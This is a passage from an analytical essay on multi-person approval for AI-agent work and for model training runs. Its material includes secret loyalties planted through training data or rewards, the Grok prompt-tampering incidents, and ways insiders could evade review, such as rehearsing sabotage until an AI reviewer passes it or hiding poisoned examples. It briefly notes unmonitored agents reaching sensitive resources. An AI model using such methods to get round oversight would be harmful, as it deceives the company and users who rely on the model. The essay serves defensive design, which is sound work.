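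To prevent this, the company would have to trace the approval as carefully as the request. The approval is independent of the people in D only if none of them influenced the approving agent's verdict, either directly or through other agents. In a company where agents constantly read one another's messages and share notes, few approvals might meet this standard. Jing's tests left out collusion between several agents, so they don't show how often this happens or how well a fixed set of rules would stop it.

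And if the deleted backups turn out to matter, nobody can question or dismiss the AI reviewer as they could Ben. Its log may explain the decision better than he could, and the company can correct its instructions or replace it, which helps a lot in preventing further mistakes. But someone still has to answer for this deletion, and whoever chose the AI reviewer approved only the use of the tool.

An AI reviewer can therefore check the work a second time, perhaps very well, but it can't replace a would-be accomplice who might refuse or a person who answers for the result. A company that wants all three from its second approver shouldn't count an AI review towards k.

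### Adding AI review without removing people

The obvious compromise is to add an AI review while still requiring the same number of people. In the notation of the counting rule, the action needs |P \ D| ≥ k and no unresolved objection from the AI reviewer. Someone outside D should decide whether to dismiss an objection and record why, since otherwise Ana could dismiss it herself.

If the people review as carefully as before, the extra check can only stop more bad changes. But they may not. Suppose Ben misses 20% of bad changes on his own. With the AI's green tick in front of him he relaxes, and misses 50% of the bad changes that the AI has passed. If the AI misses 30%, the share that gets past both is

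0.3 × 0.5 = 15%.

That is still better than 20%, so the arrangement can reduce accidents. But it can also make deliberate sabotage easier. If Ana has rehearsed her script until the AI approves it, the AI will miss it every time, and her chance of getting past Ben rises from 20% to 50%.

The remedy is similar to the one for primed double-checks. Ben should record his verdict before he sees the AI's. If the AI has found something he missed, he can withdraw his approval, but its approval shouldn't overturn his refusal. But Ben is short of time, and this order prevents him from using the AI's findings to speed up his review. For routine changes, where accidents are a bigger worry than sabotage, it may be better to let him see the findings first.

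False alarms also limit how useful an AI reviewer can be. If nearly all of Ben's 120 requests a day are harmless and the AI wrongly objects to 5% of them, someone has to read about six mistaken objections a day. At 30% there would be 36, and people would soon start dismissing them unread.

Workload can also undermine the compromise without anyone deciding to abandon it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI review partly replaced human review instead of only adding to it. The researchers advise companies to set targets for how many changes humans review and how thoroughly, decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and track the code that humans no longer read.

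The second piece of advice is probably the most important, because Ben can properly check only 18 of those 120 requests. Adding an AI review to all 120 doesn't give him any more time. The company could instead require two independent people for the few changes that are irreversible or security-critical, and rely on AI review alone for changes that are easy to undo. Most changes would then have no two-person rule, and the company should say so. Ana or her agent could describe a dangerous change as routine, so neither should choose the category. Fixed rules can assign it in the clearest cases, such as any command that deletes a backup.

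## How could the rule be applied to training runs at an AI company?

A fixed rule can detect a command that deletes a backup, but not a training run that teaches a model to serve one of the people who built it. The training run could also do much more damage, because the company may use the model in thousands of places.

AI companies usually train a language model in stages. The model first learns from a very large amount of text. In post-training, the company then teaches it to follow instructions and behave in chosen ways. An insider could interfere by adding examples to the data, altering the training code, or changing the rewards, which are scores that make the model more likely to repeat high-scoring answers. Training produces a file of weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model does, and nobody can find the insider's change by reading that file.

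### Secret loyalties

An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve the organisation that uses it while working for someone else. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that an executive at a leading AI company is the person most likely to create one, though a senior employee, a government official or a foreign power might also try.

In April 2025, they thought it would be very difficult to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing, because it took a lot of technical work and models could learn only basic deception that was easy to discover. They expect AI to remove the first obstacle. Once AI systems can do AI research, a chief executive could have them do all the work of inserting the loyalty, with few employees around to see it. The altered model could then pass the loyalty on to its successors until an army or a government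 adopted a model that was secretly loyal to one person.

Detection methods may also improve. Forethought accepts this but argues that auditors could still fail, because they may have weaker AI than the company they are checking, or too little access to its training data. This part of the argument is hard to test because it concerns systems far more capable than those of 2025. The part about labour is easier to believe, since agents already write most of the code at Anthropic.

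Suppose each person an executive approaches has an 80% chance of going along with the plan and keeping quiet, independently of the others. If the work takes ten engineers, the chance that all ten do so is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If agents do the work, the executive needs nobody's cooperation, so the chance of success is 100%. Requiring two human approvers lowers it to 64%. These numbers are invented, but a two-person rule would probably replace only part of the protection that companies used to get automatically from needing large teams.

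Forethought treats multi-party approval as one of many remedies. It suggests requiring several people's permission to use a model without guardrails, because such a model would help with almost anything, including tampering with other models. To make secret loyalties harder to insert, it recommends having several people review all the code and giving different human teams control of different stages of development, even after AI can do all the work. It also recommends audits for hidden goals and stress tests in which a team tries to insert a secret loyalty. Forethought expects many of its proposed security measures to slow work down or create legal risk.

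### The changes to Grok's prompt

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, has admitted that someone bypassed its review process to change the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok. A system prompt contains standing instructions that the chatbot reads before each conversation, and changing it does not involve training. In May 2025, Grok began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa, a largely unsupported claim, when they asked about other things.

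According to xAI's explanation, reproduced by VentureBeat, someone made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, telling it to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI said the change had "circumvented" its existing code review process for prompt changes. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company said it had investigated and reversed the change.

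xAI named nobody and didn't explain how the person avoided review. They might have edited the prompt directly, used a colleague's account or persuaded someone to approve the change unread. Counting approvers by person would have helped with a borrowed account only if the system also required proof that its owner was present, and it would have done nothing about a careless approver. If some administrators could simply skip the review, the company needed to remove that power before it worried about who the reviewers were.

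A similar problem had occurred three months earlier, in February 2025, when users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's chief engineer, Igor Babuschkin, blamed a former OpenAI employee who he said hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture. He argued that the system was working, because users could read the prompt and xAI reversed the change once they complained. That is a reasonable defence of publishing prompts, but it means the public did the review after the change had gone live.

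After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. It was still publishing prompts that July, when it released a change that Willison (2025) links to. It does not appear to have published anything showing whether it added the review checks.

Grok failed again in July, when it praised Hitler. PolitiFact noted that xAI had updated the public prompt over the preceding holiday weekend. But xAI blamed a separate code update on 7 July, which brought old instructions back into use and stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Nothing in that explanation suggests that anyone avoided a review, and several people may have approved the update and missed the problem. The incident also shows that a rule covering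 only the prompt would leave out other code that can change what Grok says.

These were about the easiest kinds of tampering to catch. The instructions were in plain English, users quickly saw strange replies, and xAI could undo the change by restoring the old text. A model with a secret loyalty to someone might give no strange replies until that person wanted them, and removing the loyalty could mean retraining the model.

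### What Anthropic has published

In an early policy post, *Frontier Model Security*, Anthropic calls "two-party control" necessary and recommends it for all systems used to develop, train, host and deploy the most advanced models. Under this rule, nobody would have permanent access to critical systems. An employee would have to ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason. Anthropic adds that even new AI companies without large resources can do this.

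"Coworker" ordinarily means a person, and the post compares the arrangement to a vault that two people open with two keys. But the coworker approves access, not a particular change, as with Ana's administrator password, so someone given access could still alter the training data.

In May 2025, Anthropic listed two-party authorisation for access to model weights among more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. A longer Anthropic report on the same protections mentions two-party authorisation systems and procedures for managing changes. The phrase "two-party authorization" doesn't specify whether the parties must be two different humans. A rule about access to weights protects better against theft than against tampering, because an insider can corrupt a model through its training data without accessing the weights.

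Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0 of its framework for managing catastrophic risks, deals with insiders more directly. It recommends stricter protections throughout the industry once AI can greatly accelerate AI research, for example by compressing two years of progress into one. Developers should then be able to argue that even malicious employees with the highest level of access would get little help in causing a catastrophe. This would probably mean restricting everyone, including the chief executive, through "compartmentalization, controls and/or monitoring". Because of the "and/or", a company could apparently meet the recommendation by monitoring people without requiring anyone's approval. The policy also suggests security roughly in line with level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which published a report on securing model weights in 2024.

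Anthropic says it can't commit to following these industry-wide recommendations on its own. It plans to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for problems, including suspicious behaviour by employees. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, as updated on 19 October 2026, sets a target of 1 January 2027 for moving towards this, and lists manipulation of training by insiders as one of the threats.

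Monitoring is more likely to work for training runs than for the deletion of a backup. A company usually tests a model before releasing it, so an alert that arrives after training has started may still be early enough. Monitoring also takes far less of people's time than approving every run. But if the person who has to act on the alert works for the insider, the records may only help a later investigation.

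The roadmap also shows how a check on training can lapse. In May 2026, Anthropic aimed to systematically check whether its training data fitted its Constitution, a published document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. In October, Anthropic reported that it had checked a representative sample of post-training data and rewards and found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, so it no longer runs the process routinely.

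That may be a sensible use of staff time, but a representative sample is much better at finding a widespread problem than a small one planted on purpose. Say an insider hides 200 examples among a million. Someone who reads 500 examples at random has about a 9.5% chance of seeing even one of the 200:

1 − 0.9998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095.

Anthropic redacts its public roadmap, partly to avoid telling attackers about its protections. An outsider therefore can't tell from these documents whether it requires two people to approve training changes.

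### One design for a post-training change

Suppose Ana moves to an AI company and wants to change how its main model answers legal questions. Her agents have collected 2,000 new examples, and her colleague Omar's agent has written a program that scores the model's answers. The company could handle her request like this:

1. The approval software makes a manifest, a list of everything that determines what the run will do. It contains digests of the code, each data file, the reward program, the settings and the weights from which training will start.
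2. The software traces every agent session that contributed to the change and lists the people who directed them. If it can't trace a session, it refuses the request.
3. Two people from other reporting lines read the change and sign the manifest's digest, each on their own device.
4. A launch service, which alone holds the credentials to start this kind of run, computes the digest again from the files themselves. It starts the run only if the result matches what the approvers signed.
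5. If anyone edits a file or a setting, the digest changes and the old approvals no longer work.

The digest is

h = H(code, data list, rewards, settings, starting weights),

where H is again the function that computes digests. The manifest must not contain anything that can change later, such as "use the newest reward model" or the address of a live website. In some kinds of post-training, the model also learns from answers that it writes during the run. Nobody can approve those in advance, so the approvers have to judge the tasks and the program that scores the answers.

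Once the software has traced the sessions, it can work out who may approve:

| Person | Part in the change | Reports to | Can approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Directed the agents that collected the data | Head of training | No, she directed the work |
| Omar | Directed the agent that wrote the reward program | Head of research | No, he directed the work |
| Ben | None | Head of training | No, he shares a boss with Ana |
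| Eva | None | Head of security | Yes |
| Lena | None | Head of model testing | Yes |

The counting rule alone would let Ben approve the change. The reporting-line rule excludes him because the head of training could tell Ana in person to request the change and Ben to approve it, and no delegation chain would record either conversation. This is a rough precaution, since friends in different departments can also approve each other's requests as favours.

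Everyone in the company ultimately reports to the chief executive, so if the chief executive directed the work, no employee is in a separate reporting line. At least one approval should then come from outside management, perhaps from an independent director with a technical adviser.

Eva and Lena shouldn't have to read a million examples, because the software can show them what has changed since the last approved run. If Ana has hidden 200 bad examples among her 2,000 new ones, a reviewer who reads 50 of them at random has about a 99.5% chance of coming across at least one bad example. Ana could spread the bad examples over several requests, so the reviewers should sometimes look at everything added in the past few months together.

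Reviewers might still not recognise a bad example. Experiments have shown that a model can pick up a trait, such as a preference for a particular animal, from data that another model generated, even when the data never mentions the trait. It therefore helps to check which model produced the data and whether two people approved that model. If Ana's agents generated the examples with a private model that she trained, Eva could reject them for that reason, even if she found nothing wrong with the text.

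A computer may fail during the run, or the training may become unstable so that someone needs to change a setting. The approvers could allow restarts from saved copies of the weights, provided the training system records a digest of each copy so that nobody can substitute another. They could also approve a range for a setting in advance. A change outside that range, or any change to the data or rewards, would need new approval.

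When the run ends, the training system should record a digest of the finished weights next to the manifest. Forethought proposes taking this digest immediately after training, keeping it in several safe places and checking it regularly. The digest detects later tampering but can't show whether the training was honest, so the company also needs the manifest. The company could then refuse to use any weights that didn't come from an approved run. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether a model's output comes from a specific set of weights, which could show that the approved model is the one answering.

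### Who controls the rule

An insider who administers the list of approvers could add a friend to it, and one who maintains the launch service could change its code to require no approvals. Changes to the list and the service should therefore need the same independent approvals as a training run, from people who don't administer either. If a single administrator controls the computers the service runs on, these rules won't restrain that person, for the same reason that Multichain's divided key didn't restrain its chief executive.

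New approvers should also have to wait, say a week, before they can approve anything. Every existing approver would get a notice on the first day, and any of them could object. The delay would stop someone from adding a friend as an approver on Friday evening and launching a run before Monday. It would cause an honest company little trouble, as long as it adds approvers before it needs them.

Removing approvers is harder to regulate. If Eva loses her signing device, the company has to suspend her account immediately, but an executive could use the same power to shrink the pool of approvers. Suppose there are twelve approvers, two of whom do whatever the chief executive wants, and the software picks two at random for each request. The chance of picking both of them is 1 in 66. Suspending eight of the other ten raises it to 1 in 6, and suspending all ten makes it certain. The launch service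 could refuse new runs whenever the pool falls below a set size, such as nine, until replacements have served their waiting period.

Executives can also dismiss approvers or abolish the rule. Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed protections, but expects this to be harder when people have already adopted them, understand the reasons for them and don't find them too burdensome. It also says that some protections, such as government oversight, are outside the leader's control. A company could require its board to hear from any dismissed approver and to approve any change to the rule. These requirements would help much less if the chief executive controls the board.

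A secret loyalty has to stay secret, and a chief executive who openly dismisses ten approvers and then launches an unreviewed run will give the staff, and possibly the government, a good reason to examine the model. So a rule that a leader can remove only in public may still protect against secret loyalties, though it would not stop a leader who doesn't care who knows.

Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, from April 2026, lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from its management, request external reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. This power does not extend to training runs.

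### Emergencies

Companies often keep an emergency override for urgent work, but stopping a model is very different from training one. One person should be able to stop a run, take a model offline or restore an earlier approved version without anyone else's approval. When Grok started repeating a political claim, for example, there was no good reason to wait for two people's approval before removing the prompt.

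Few emergencies require a company to start training a new version within the hour. It could reasonably have no override for that at all, and rely on the earlier version while the approvers are asleep. If the company does want one, perhaps because a live model has a dangerous flaw that all earlier versions share, the override should:

- cover only the one manifest that someone submits with it;
- alert every approver and a contact outside the company at once;
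- expire after a day unless two independent people approve the run;
- prevent the new model from training or grading other models until they do.

The last condition limits how far a secret loyalty could spread if someone faked the emergency. The company should also count how often people use the override. If they use it every week, either the normal process is too slow or somebody is using the override to avoid it.

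### Copies of the record outside the company

An insider who controls the log could launch a run and delete the evidence. The launch service can make this detectable by including a digest of all the previous entries in each new one. If Lᵢ is the digest after entry i,

Lᵢ = H(Lᵢ₋₁, entry i).

An insider who alters an old entry then changes every digest after it. This exposes the alteration only if somebody else holds copies of the digests, since the insider could otherwise recalculate them all. An outside auditor could receive each new digest as the service produces it. The company can share the digests without revealing anything useful about its data or methods.

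The auditor's copies would show if someone had rewritten the record, but not if someone had left a run out of it. To address this gap, the launch service could wait for the auditor's receipt before starting each run. The company then couldn't train if the auditor's computers failed, so it might use three auditors and require receipts from any two. One of the three could be a group of independent evaluators based inside the company. Anthropic recently committed to embedding such evaluators, although it hasn't proposed giving them this job.

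The launch service's records would still not include activity outside it. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi's commentary on the company's August 2026 report, includes a section on an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Even an excellent record of approved runs would be little use if agents like these could reach the training computers without going through the launch service.

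### Which runs need people

Requiring two people to approve every run would be impractical. Suppose a company's agents launch 400 runs a day and each of the two approvers needs half an hour per run, for a total of 400 hours of reviewing a day. If each person can review for six hours a day, the company would need 67 reviewers, and they would spend most of their time on small experiments that nobody will use. If the rule covered only runs that change an important model, and there were six of those a day, the reviews would take six hours in total.

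Forethought points out that technical staff frequently fine-tune models, meaning that they train an existing model a little further, and that any fine-tuning could produce one that breaks the company's rules. So a small run isn't necessarily a safe one. It makes more sense to ask what the company will let the resulting model do:

| Action | Approval |
|---|---|
| Train an experimental model that can't reach sensitive systems | None, within fixed limits |
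| Try many settings with the same approved data, rewards and code | Two people approve the whole batch |
| Train a model that will serve customers or do sensitive work inside the company | Two independent people |
| Let an experimental model generate training data for another model, or grade it | Two independent people |
| Use a model without guardrails | Two independent people, for a limited time |
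| Change the approver list or the launch service | Two independent people, then a delay |
| Stop a run or restore an approved version | One person |

The fourth row is important because without it, someone could train a secretly loyal model as an experiment and then use it to produce the data for the main model. Approving a batch also leaves a small gap, because if Ana's agents train 200 versions, she can pick the one that happens to suit her. The manifest should therefore state in advance how the company will choose among them.

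Even with a sensible list, a small company may not have enough approvers. If five people at a company understand post-training and three of them directed the agents, only two are left to approve the work, and both may report to the same manager as the other three. One approver could come from another field, such as security. That person would be worse at spotting a subtle flaw in the rewards but could still check where the data came from, refuse a bad request and answer for the approval. The company could also keep one or two specialists out of the work for a month at a time so that they remain eligible to review it, though that would leave only three or four to do the work. It could also use an outside reviewer, if it will trust one with its methods.

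Approval will also slow down the runs that matter most. Waiting a day for Eva and Lena matters little when a run takes three weeks, but it's a serious delay for a team that wants to try a new reward program every afternoon. The team can try those programs on experimental models without approval and request it only before using one on the main model. Competitors that don't require a second person's approval would still move a little faster, and the company's managers will feel that pressure most just before a release, when the approvers have the least time to review requests.
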